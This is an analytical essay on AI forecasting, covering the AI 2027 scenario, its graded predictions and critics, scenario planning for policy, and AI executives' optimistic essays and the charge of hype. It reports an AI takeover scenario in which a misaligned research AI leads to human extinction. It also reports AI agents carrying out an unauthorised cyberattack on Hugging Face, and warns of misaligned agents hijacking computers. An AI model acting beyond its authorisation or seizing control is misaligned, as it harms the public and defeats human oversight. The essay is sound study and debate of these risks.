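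Even a writer who tries hard to be accurate can show only one of the possible outcomes. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien ship holding a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Characters may be ignorant, but their author can't write "I don't know", even about the colour of somebody's earrings. Readers get all these choices under one short title, so dozens of separate guesses feel like a single idea to accept or reject.

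Yudkowsky thought the worst effect of other people's stories was that they stop us from imagining anything for ourselves. When a question has a huge number of possible answers, most of the work is finding the few that deserve attention. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put people in capsules has skipped that work.

The combination matters because a story can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely, as with Sable's route to power. If 20 independent steps are each 90% likely, the chance that all of them happen is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. That chance rises to 36% if each step is 95% likely, and to 82% if each is 99% likely.

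However, the steps in a sensible story aren't independent. If AI learns to do most programming, faster AI research becomes more likely, so the right figure for a later step is its probability *given* the earlier ones. Multiplying the steps' probabilities also gives only the chance that every step happens as described, while readers need to know how likely something broadly similar is. If a story has two governments sign a treaty in March and they sign it in June, the story didn't happen as described, but it still helped anyone who used it to prepare for a treaty.

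### What a writer gains from dates

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, joined AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast the future of AI. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he told the journalist Jasmine Sun about a workshop there where everyone wrote a short account of the future. Some invented a character and described her day in 2035. Others, including Kokotajlo, started from the present and attached dates to events.

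He thinks fiction and forecasts differ in what the writer is trying to do. Most fiction writers want to entertain or prove a point, and he considers their work dangerous to learn from because they aren't trying to represent reality correctly. A forecaster is trying to guess what will happen. This is a fair answer to people who call every scenario science fiction, but it doesn't remove Yudkowsky's difficulty, since a sincere forecaster who writes a story still has to pick one course of events.

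Kokotajlo expanded his workshop piece into *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Writing it made him ask what chatbots would say when asked about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to repeat an approved line, and that users would find this dull and demand more personality. He says he would never have thought about it if he hadn't been going through the years one at a time.

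Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date on Kokotajlo's 2021 post could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Alexander worked on *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, and Kokotajlo says he got a number of things wrong, including AI propaganda, which has been less effective than he feared. One good result is also limited evidence of skill, because people remember the scenarios that came true and forget the others. Kokotajlo would presumably reply that few others were written. He thinks dozens of people could have done as well in 2021, but they were busy building AI or trying to make it safe, and people who write nothing down can't be shown to be wrong.

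Part of the purpose of a detailed forecast is that it can be proved wrong. Anyone can check a prediction that a certain company will be worth $500 billion by June, but no event could show that "AI will transform society" was a mistake. Dates also help people find out where they disagree. Two people who have each written a one-page scenario can compare them and discover that they expect the same next three years, after which one expects an explosion in AI abilities and the other a gradual change in the economy. At one of Kokotajlo's exercises, participants wrote scenarios for three hours, then taped them to a wall in order of speed and read them.

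The method can also turn up consequences that the team hadn't considered, as it did in a war game for *AI 2027*. The players asked their imaginary AIs to build a reliable lie detector, which made a treaty between the United States and China easier because each side could test the other's leaders every day. The player acting as president also used it to check the loyalty of his own people, many of whom failed, and the game ended with a coup and a countercoup. A war game is a good source of questions, but it gives no reason to think that such a lie detector is possible.

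### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland began the scenario together, and others joined later. It took about five people more than half a year. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and wrote it all again. When they reached the strangest months of 2027, they ran war games and borrowed ideas from them. More than 100 people commented on the December 2024 draft. Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more exciting but kept the team's events.

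The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which uses each of its AIs to build the next one faster. Agent-1, in late 2025, greatly helps with AI research. Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and learns continuously. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it are thinking at about 50 times human speed. OpenBrain's researchers can't tell whether it is aligned, and a Chinese company is two months behind.

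The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and by 2035 laboratories and data centres cover the Earth. Humanity is extinct, apart from some bioengineered creatures that sit in offices approving of everything. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain gives up Agent-4 for AIs that people can understand better, and a small group ends up in charge of the world. The team wrote the race ending first. They say they weren't aiming for any particular conclusion and added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

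The stated goal of AI 2027 was "predictive accuracy", but its scenario ran faster than the team expected events to go. The team considered 2027 the most likely year, while Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030 or later. Soon after publication, Kokotajlo told Sun that some people thought the team was more confident than it was, but that most didn't seem to make this mistake. He was probably too hopeful. After the November note about its medians, the AI Futures Project published another clarification in January 2026, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". When a commenter accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone that only a year or two was left, he answered that the team had always given probabilities spread over several years. The commenter replied that 2027 had become the team's claim to fame.

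### The marks so far

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first months of the scenario with what had happened. Each numerical prediction got a pace, so that 100% meant progress as fast as in the story and 50% meant half as fast. Some of the results were:

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
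| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Lead over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, but they thought this was a worse guide because seven of the predictions concerned computing power. They also found that most of the story's descriptions had held up. For example, AI agents for everyday tasks were impressive in demonstrations but little used, while coding agents were starting to change programmers' work. They admitted that some of these descriptions were easy to get right because they were already true in April 2025.

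In July 2026 they added that newer data pointed to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. Some of this rise may not reflect faster progress, because the team had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been badly wrong. They also dropped some predictions about computing power that had mostly come true, and dropping those would have lowered the average.

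The August report also lists new misses. In the story, the Chinese government pulls its AI companies together in mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power, but the team found no sign of this. They also expected the public to become much more aware of AI, but the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no change, and they now wonder whether they chose the wrong survey. But Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, close to the six months in the story.

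*AI 2027* depends above all on AI speeding up AI research, and the newsletter Second Thoughts found it more worrying that the authors had given themselves only 17% on that measure. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that the mark was low mostly because they had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. The speedup was smaller than they had forecast, but it was growing at a similar rate. They added that the revenue of the leading companies had since moved further ahead of the story. The newsletter's author accepted the corrections but thought the revenue supported both sides, because sales of about $60 billion a year at OpenAI and Anthropic are extraordinary for such a young technology but low for AI as capable as its test scores suggest.

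A reader of the same newsletter raised what may be the most important doubt. He wrote that *AI 2027* is two stories. In the first, things go on much as before until early 2027. In the second, AI leaps from doing well on tests to taking over most office work. Good grades for the first story are weak evidence for the second. The grades so far show that *AI 2027* reflects an understanding of how AI companies have been developing, which is useful, but they don't cover the explosion in AI abilities, the takeover or either of the endings.

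### How the criticisms have aged

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, attacked the story soon after it came out. He thought it was written like a thriller but "crafted to look like science", and that it relied on narrative technique rather than forecasting. His best evidence was how the story moves from one agent to the next. Agent-2 improves because data centres full of its copies generate artificial training data day and night. Marcus replied that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to do it for questions such as what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones. When the story reaches Agent-3, readers are told that the president has seen it in a briefing but learn little about how it works. A forecaster shouldn't skip over a gap this way, even though a novelist can.

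He also calculated the odds of a story that needs eight independent things to happen, assuming each has a 5% chance. The chance of all eight is about one in 26 billion, and he concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid. But he chose the 5% himself, and the result depends almost entirely on that choice. At 70% each, the chance is about 6%. He also treated late steps inconsistently. He wrote, reasonably, that one late step moves the whole timetable back, but in the multiplication he counted a late step as one that never happens.

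Events have weakened part of Marcus's case. He called it a longshot that AI agents would be a great help with AI research by the end of 2025, and thought it far more likely that such systems would remain demonstrations for years. But by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI was helping researchers a good deal with code but much less with the rest of their work, so the story's forecast was early, though not by years. Marcus's complaint about the later agents still holds. He called one of the team's long supplements on its reasoning thoughtful, but noted that at most it supports the claim that superhuman programming *could* arrive by 2027. A reader of the main story could easily miss that limit.

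MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives one staff member's views and not the institute's, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth", even though the staff member expected a similar catastrophe on a similar timetable. At each point the AI 2027 team asked what was most likely to happen next, and plans made that way tend to run late because they leave out delays.

Suppose ten kinds of shock could disrupt AI development over the next few years, such as a war over Taiwan or a scandal at a leading company, and each has an independent 10% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 35%, while the chance that only the war happens is about 4%, as it is for each of the other shocks. So a writer who wants the most likely story should leave them all out, even though there is a 65% chance of at least one. Shocks can speed things up, but the staff member thought that the worst of them could slow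 things down by more. The most likely story will therefore usually be too fast, and the staff member predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* and say it was.

This criticism has held up best. Progress has been slower than in the story on every overall grade. The staff member also predicted that the leading American companies would stay close together, as they have, and doubted that China would suddenly "wake up". The authors could reply that they told readers their median forecasts were later. The staff member agreed that they had, but wished they had done so more visibly than in a footnote.

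Others went after the statistical model behind the dates. It used the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes these figures. The blogger titotal objected in June 2025 to a version of the model in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, then an infinite number of doublings takes

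5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

Assuming that kind of acceleration means assuming that AI will manage tasks of any length within about four years, whether it starts with tasks of one minute or one hour. Sun reports titotal's wider criticism that such errors gave the story a dangerous illusion of certainty. Separately, the team has admitted that a graph it shared contained a mistake. By February 2026, progress in time horizons was at 66% of the pace predicted by the original graph and 104% of the pace predicted by the corrected curve.

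The team now concedes most of this. In its August report, the AI Futures Project says that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace programmers. Lifland distrusted the original model from the start. It gave December 2028 as the arrival date for an AI that can do all the work of the best programmers, but he put his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

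Their preferred method is now easier to check. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers and assumes that the extra speed, beyond the 1x of an unaided programmer, keeps doubling. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers at AI companies work twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that at about 20x a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and ends around May 2028. But one METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04x to 1.2x. Starting from 1.2x, the same calculation gives May 2029, and starting from 1.04x, it gives spring 2030.

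The team's forecasts have moved in both directions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, mainly because AI agents had improved at programming faster than he expected. The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. The team was somewhat reassured that methods using time horizons, programming speed and company revenue all gave similar dates, but it admitted that its choice of numbers might have been subconsciously biased towards the answers it already believed.

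In autumn 2026 outsiders still disagreed about whether the evidence supported earlier or later dates. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's and Google's records of their own staff's AI use show AI managing much shorter tasks than the scenario or METR's trend would suggest, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. He also says that the forecasters did their best when no such data existed. Thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the team's latest move towards earlier dates is in the right direction. He puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research arriving in 2027 at a little under 50%, lower than the team's estimate, and warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

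The story has also reached people who will never read the supplements. Millions watched AI in Context's 2025 film of *AI 2027*. The authors can't control how others retell the story, but they chose its title, which is easier to remember than their median forecasts.

Kokotajlo's main answer to the charge of false certainty is to call for more scenarios. He agrees that the chance of this exact story coming true is extremely small, and he would like readers to have a tree of possible futures, with *AI 2027* as one branch. Few alternatives exist so far. A contest for them drew about 15 entries, most of which he thought were poor. In one, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved on to global government. He would most like to see detailed scenarios by optimists, who often skip the question of how anyone will make AI safe.

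### Testing a policy against a story

A scenario can be useful even if it never comes true, because people can test plans against it. This method, called scenario scrutiny, shaped *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the writer should ask at each step what happens next and whether everybody is acting in their own interests.

Many policies run into problems as soon as someone works out what would happen next. The writer Gwern asked what America would do with a year's lead over China in the race to AGI. It could attack Chinese computers, sell China the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up, but people who want to win the race rarely say which they have in mind. Similarly, retraining programmes could move workers who lose office jobs to AI into manual work, but the same AI may also be good at designing robots to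 do that work.

The team found a fault in its plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, but noticed that much of the technology for checking that neither side was cheating didn't exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. An abstract list of recommendations could have included the agreement and omitted the technology needed to verify it.

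But the result of a test depends on which story is used. The team argues that making AI companies liable for harm would do little in the world of *AI 2027*, where a company with a possibly misaligned AI is two months ahead of a Chinese rival. In a world where the main danger is criminals misusing AI, courts would still be working and liability could do a lot. The team accepts this, and suggests that supporters of a modest policy ask how much they must distort their usual picture of the future before the policy matters.

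Readers found other gaps. One said that Donald Trump often doesn't act in his country's interests, so a test that assumes rational governments is useless. Kokotajlo replied that a plan can rely on somebody acting against their incentives if its author argues that they will. Another reader pointed out in a comment to the AI Futures Project that every scenario assumes, without saying so, who is allowed to decide and who obeys. A story in which governments pause AI for a year doesn't test anything if no one actually has the power to order a pause.

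The team also acknowledges that a story doesn't show which details matter, that busy officials may not have time to read it, and that its author may become more confident without becoming less confused. The team compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which should be required to win the contract but isn't enough on its own.

The biggest risk, in its view, is fixing on a single scenario. Suppose one policy would be worth 10 if something like *AI 2027* happened and nothing otherwise, while another would be worth 4 in any future. Someone who has just read the story will prefer the first policy, but it is better only if such a future is more than 40% likely.

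An alternative is to write several futures and look for policies that do reasonably well in all of them. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (existential risk) proposes this, arguing that neither experts nor forecasting methods can reliably predict AI. The Centre for Future Generations gave each of its five scenarios two endings, so the outcome depends partly on choices made along the way. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British government published in June 2026, contains five futures that differ on six uncertainties. It deliberately leaves out any action by the British government, so officials can add their own policy to each future and see what it changes.

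Officials can use scenarios like these without believing any of them, and they are less likely to plan for a single imagined year. But GO-Science also says the real future will contain elements of all five, so it is hard to imagine an event that would prove its scenarios wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo could score *AI 2027* at 65% because they had committed to one course of events.

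## Optimistic advocacy by AI companies and the charge of hype

The people who run AI companies also describe the future, and they sell the technology that is meant to produce it. Investors, politicians and job applicants read their essays. Too much optimism loses a forecaster some credibility, but it may help an executive raise more money, at least for a while.

*Hype* is promotion that leads people to expect more from a technology than the evidence supports. A sincere promoter can still produce hype, and a forecast that fails is not necessarily hype. Critics who call an essay hype therefore need to do more than point out that its author is rich. They need to show what the essay leads readers to expect and how good the evidence is.

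### Why Amodei had said so little about benefits

Dario Amodei and his company, Anthropic, had talked so much about the dangers of AI that people often took him for a pessimist. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he gave four reasons for emphasizing the risks. One was that market forces would bring many of the benefits anyway, while people could still change how large the risks were. Another was that AI companies that promote AI's benefits can look like propagandists trying to distract from its drawbacks. He added that it's bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", which is financial slang for praising your own investments.

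He also disliked how some leaders talk about advanced AI, as though they were prophets leading their people to salvation. Finally, he thought writers who discuss radical futures include too much science fiction, such as uploaded minds and space travel, because it makes their claims seem unreal and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future people should want.

Dario Amodei's first reason for usually not promoting AI's benefits, that they are coming anyway, is also an argument against writing "Machines of Loving Grace". He answered that fear isn't enough to make people cooperate, and that they also need hope. He followed his rule of avoiding science fiction until near the end of the essay, where he compared his vision to Iain M. Banks's Culture and admitted in a footnote that he was breaking the rule.

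### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei explained his reasoning, so readers can check much of it. He defined *powerful AI* as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do whatever a person can do through a computer. By his definition, it can also work on its own for days or weeks, and millions of copies can run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

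He then asked how much that intelligence would help. Brilliant biologists still have to wait for cells to grow, and brilliant physicists can't choose between theories without data. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits slow people down, and nothing travels faster than light. So he rejected the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days. He also rejected the idea that it would add very little, because he could think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster.

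He was most confident about biology. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress. He guessed that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Ten times the usual speed for 5–10 years gives 50–100 years of progress, which he called the "compressed 21st century".

That headline depends almost entirely on the assumed tenfold speedup. At three times the usual speed, the same 5–10 years would bring only 15–30 years of progress. Amodei's evidence for the tenfold figure is that talent seems to limit these discoveries more than slow experiments do. A few people make most of them, often repeatedly. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Many discoveries also came from small projects that few people had thought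 promising. These are good reasons, but they all come from discoveries already made. If some discoveries need 40 years of experiments, they wouldn't be on his list yet.

His forecast for cancer goes further than the trend he cites. Death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year, so he concluded that people are already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. If the fall continues until 2100, the death rate will be about 22% of what it was when he wrote (0.98⁷⁶), which would eliminate most cancer deaths. But he also thought that reductions of 95% or more were possible. At 2% a year, a century of progress would cut the rate by 87%, and a 95% reduction would take about 148 years. He relied on new treatments to make up the difference, such as drugs that stop cancers when they first appear. He may be right about those treatments, but the past decline in death rates isn't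 evidence that they will work.

Amodei was much less sure about poverty. In his "dream scenario", poor countries' economies would grow by 20% a year, bringing sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5–10 years. Ten years of such growth would raise the region's income per person from his figure of about $2,000 to about $12,400, close to China's level, but five years would raise it only to about $5,000. Population growth would lower both results.

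He claimed even less about politics, writing that he saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy or peace. He wanted democratic countries to form a coalition, get well ahead in AI, and offer its benefits to countries that joined. So the essay contains a confident forecast about medicine, a hope about poverty and a political proposal. People who remember only the cures will think he was equally confident about everything.

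### Altman's gentle version

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a shorter optimistic case in June 2025. The *singularity* is a supposed point at which technology improves so fast that life changes beyond recognition. According to Fortune (2026), the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise the term in 2005, when he predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and people and computers would more or less merge around 2045.

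In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman claimed that the singularity had already begun and would feel quite ordinary. He wrote that people who are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He thought the least likely part of the work was over, because scientists had already found the ideas that led to current systems. He expected progress to reinforce itself as AI sped up AI research, income from AI paid for more data centres, and robots eventually built other robots. In the 2030s, he predicted, intelligence and energy would become so abundant that people with good governments could, in theory, have anything else.

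Altman avoids a common fault of utopias, which is seeming alien. People in his 2030s still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He also points out that a farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs, and hopes the jobs of the distant future will look just as fake to us and feel just as important to the people doing them.

He did acknowledge that a small misalignment could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system, and that whole classes of jobs would disappear. He suggested first solving the alignment problem, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. This order is sensible, but he wrote as though solving alignment were a routine task. He expected people to find new work because they had done so after the industrial revolution, but that adjustment took generations, and he expected AI to advance much faster.

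Near the end of his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman wrote that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was well within reach. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, used the same phrase in 1954 to describe the electricity his listeners' children would have, but household electricity is still metered.

In another post, from September, Altman (2025) wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, "maybe" AI could work out how to cure cancer, or how to give every student on Earth a personal tutor. Without enough computing power, he continued, people would have to choose between the two, and since nobody wants to make that choice, "let's go build". He hedged the first claim with "maybe", but the choice makes sense only if the cure is nearly certain. He gave no reason why 10 gigawatts would be enough for either, and he promised to explain later in the year how OpenAI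 would pay for its plans. The post does not support the conclusion that more data centres would mean a cure for cancer.

### A manifesto with enemies

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the software company Netscape and later a technology venture capital firm, left out most of the caveats. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that more technology can solve any material problem. He wanted everyone to use as much energy as people in rich countries do, then a thousand times more, and he thought the world's population could easily grow to 50 billion. His evidence includes an impressive list of successes, such as indoor heating for cold and vaccines for pandemics, but the list doesn't show how often technology fails.

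Andreessen's best argument is that if AI could prevent deaths, slowing it down would let some people die who could have been saved. He called this "a form of murder". Amodei has made the same point more gently, noting that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Andreessen's argument that delaying AI would lead to more deaths is serious, but it should also count the deaths that AI might cause. Cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year. If AI could halve that, each year of delay would lead to about 5 million more deaths. A 0.06% chance of killing all 8 billion people also amounts to about 5 million deaths on average. So a one-year delay would save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that happen each year, the threshold would be only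 about 0.75 percentage points. The calculation doesn't matter if the risk is zero, but Andreessen gives little reason to think it is.

Andreessen also cites a finding by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, and concludes from it that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". The figure suggests that most of the gains from technology go to people other than its inventors. But it is an average, so it doesn't show who receives the other 98%, or whether a technology that might end humanity would follow the same pattern.

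Andreessen lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of what he calls a six-decade "demoralization campaign". He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he describes those who hold the ideas as resentful captives who need help to escape. That makes it easy to dismiss anyone who reports a problem. It is also hard to reconcile with his praise for free debate and the scientific method, since an honest test of a technology can reveal problems.

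Andreessen insists that he isn't a utopian and lists More's *Utopia* among his enemies. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer has a point. Andreessen accepts that people are imperfect and says change comes in small steps, but he wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity", and the society he describes is far better than ours with hardly any downsides. He also calls his philosophy material and not political, although free markets are central to it and central planning is one of its enemies.

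### What has to go right

Amodei was more open about his assumptions. He set out to describe the world "if everything goes right", and he assumed that powerful AI would arrive fairly soon. He also assumed that it would be aligned, noting that if it weren't, "we're back to talking about risks". This sets aside the possibility that AI escapes human control and most of the ways terrorists or criminals could misuse it. He did discuss some other dangers, including AI-powered dictatorship and cures that reach the poor late or never.

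It is honest to describe what would happen if a condition were met, as long as readers remember the condition. They may not, and Amodei doesn't always repeat it. In September 2026 he opened an essay by stating his belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and turned to the risks only in the following paragraph. His use of "could" still makes the claim defensible, but a newspaper that quotes only the first paragraph will report the benefits without the assumption that the dangers have been avoided.

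In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, objected that the condition was unrealistic. He argued that nobody knows how to control the kind of AI that Amodei's proposed coalition would be racing to build, so the winner would lose control of it too. If Tegmark is right, the strategy in the fourth part of Amodei's essay makes the assumption behind the first three parts less likely to hold. Amodei could answer that dictatorships will build powerful AI anyway and that democracies would be more careful. Describing the benefits in more detail won't settle this factual disagreement.

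The essay also shows some signs of wish-fulfilment. Amodei trained as a biologist, and he gave biology the most detailed and confident treatment. He wrote later that the essay had felt like giving form to beautiful music that had been in his head for years. He also suggested that many different attempts to imagine a good world produce roughly the same vision. Karnofsky, by contrast, found that none of the utopias he tested pleased most people very much. But Amodei's list of cures is easier to defend than his politics, because almost everyone wants to eliminate diseases such as malaria.

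Altman's critics focused on his tone. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked him for publishing his thoughts, then accused him of telling readers that things will be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Zvi expects AI to go badly unless people work hard to prevent it; someone who shares Altman's expectations would find the same tone reasonable. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer", though its writer favours faster growth. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) was ruder, comparing his statements to a teenager's first science fiction novel. It also summed up his thesis as AI being "all upside", which is unfair, because Altman did write that whole classes of jobs would go and that some things would "go really wrong". A fairer complaint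 is that he wrote much less about the harms than about the benefits.

### From hope to a slower pace

In January 2026, Amodei turned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asked what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million geniuses appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. The country might have hostile aims of its own, terrorists might use its citizens, or a dictator might control it. It might also put most people out of work, or change life so fast that society couldn't cope. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay's remedies were more worth reading than its warnings.

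Amodei had earlier warned against prophecies of salvation, and he now warned against prophecies of doom as well. He said that nothing in the essay was meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood", and he preferred limited rules until there was stronger evidence. But he also thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". If one company stopped, others would soon build the same thing, and if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw room only for a slight slowdown, which democracies might make possible by denying their rivals advanced chips.

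By September, Amodei had changed his mind about how much restraint was needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports his two reasons, that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

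He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access to check whether they were following their own safety rules. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on shared standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, those countries' governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope that slowing down might allow "an extra year or two" for making AI safer.

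The two essays differ less than their headlines suggest. In both, Amodei opposes a complete halt and wants to keep advanced chips from China. But in January he thought that substantially slowing AI was out of the question, and in September he called for companies to slow down together and for governments to seek agreement even with dictatorships. He told readers that he had changed his mind over the previous few months and named the events that convinced him, as an advocate who changes his position ought to do. He did not explain in the opening pages how the obstacles he had described in January had become easier to overcome, and the obstacle of authoritarian countries continuing to develop AI remained.

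Amodei (2026) followed in November with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected the view of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He had made a similar argument in 2024 as a reason for talking about risks rather than benefits.

Altman also shifted his position. According to Fortune, he said in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, that for the first time in more than a decade he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence. In September he agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators.

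### A promise too distant to break

Critics of hype complain that particular claims are exaggerated, but their deeper objection is that they think optimistic visions of AI give companies power now, whether or not the promised future arrives.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves uses *deep hype* to mean promises of a transformed civilisation that rest on many uncertainties and extend into an undefined future. Ordinary product hype usually ends when people can buy the product and see what it does. Deep hype can keep attracting money, attention and belief for a long time because people can't check its promises in the present. Such critics worry that private companies will come to seem the natural guardians of humanity's future, and that democratic control will look like an obstacle.

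The account of deep hype fits the distant promises in the company essays well, but the nearer ones less well. Amodei's 5–10 years begin only when powerful AI arrives, so if it arrives late, the cures can be late without his having been wrong. Altman wrote that it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, which is probably true and rules nothing out. But both men also made claims that people can check much sooner, and Amodei defined powerful AI in enough detail for readers to argue about whether it has arrived.

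The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, made a related case in *Artificial Power* (2025), which described AGI as an argument to end all other arguments. If AGI will cure disease and solve climate change, complaints about electricity bills, working conditions or copyright look petty by comparison. Altman's choice between curing cancer and teaching every child has this effect, because nobody worried about a local power station wants to oppose either. The institute's point holds even if AGI does lead to a cure, because somebody would still have to decide where the data centres go and who pays for them.

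This is the critics' strongest argument, but it doesn't show that the essays are false. A government might ignore the neighbours when it builds a hospital, and patients would still get better. The critics need a separate argument that the benefits are unlikely, and some of them just assume this.

### Whether warnings sell AI

Some critics think that talk of extinction is also a form of promotion. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and merely adds that they are frightening. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of paradise and of doom both exaggerate what AI can do. A company that says its product might kill everyone implies that the product is extremely powerful. It can then present itself as the responsible owner of something dangerous, and may welcome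 rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sceptics may find it suspicious that they kept building it. Quartz thought Amodei's January essay also read as a "positioning statement". By September there was money at stake. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft of the papers it needs to sell shares to the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found readers who called the September essay "a marketing ploy" and others who thought slowing down was nowhere near enough. He also reports that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

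People who call AI companies' warnings hype often combine two claims. The first is that warnings make AI seem more powerful, which is probably true, since a dangerous machine sounds more impressive than a useless one. The second is that executives give the warnings for that reason. This is hard to verify, and executives can have several motives at once. Many people who warn about AI have no AI products to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, which is hard to explain as advertising.

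An executive risks little by saying that AI is dangerous. Letting outsiders watch how the company trains its models is riskier, because they may find something embarrassing. Agreeing to a limit on progress could mean giving up a great deal, although a limit that kept companies in their current order would benefit the leaders. So the commitment on evaluators is better evidence of sincerity than any essay, and agreeing to a coordinated slowdown is harder to interpret.

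Amodei's warning may be true whatever his motive. The Indian Express reports that he warned that misaligned agents might, within six to 12 months, create persistent networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is specific enough for people to check in 2027, which would be better than guessing from his financial interests whether it will happen.

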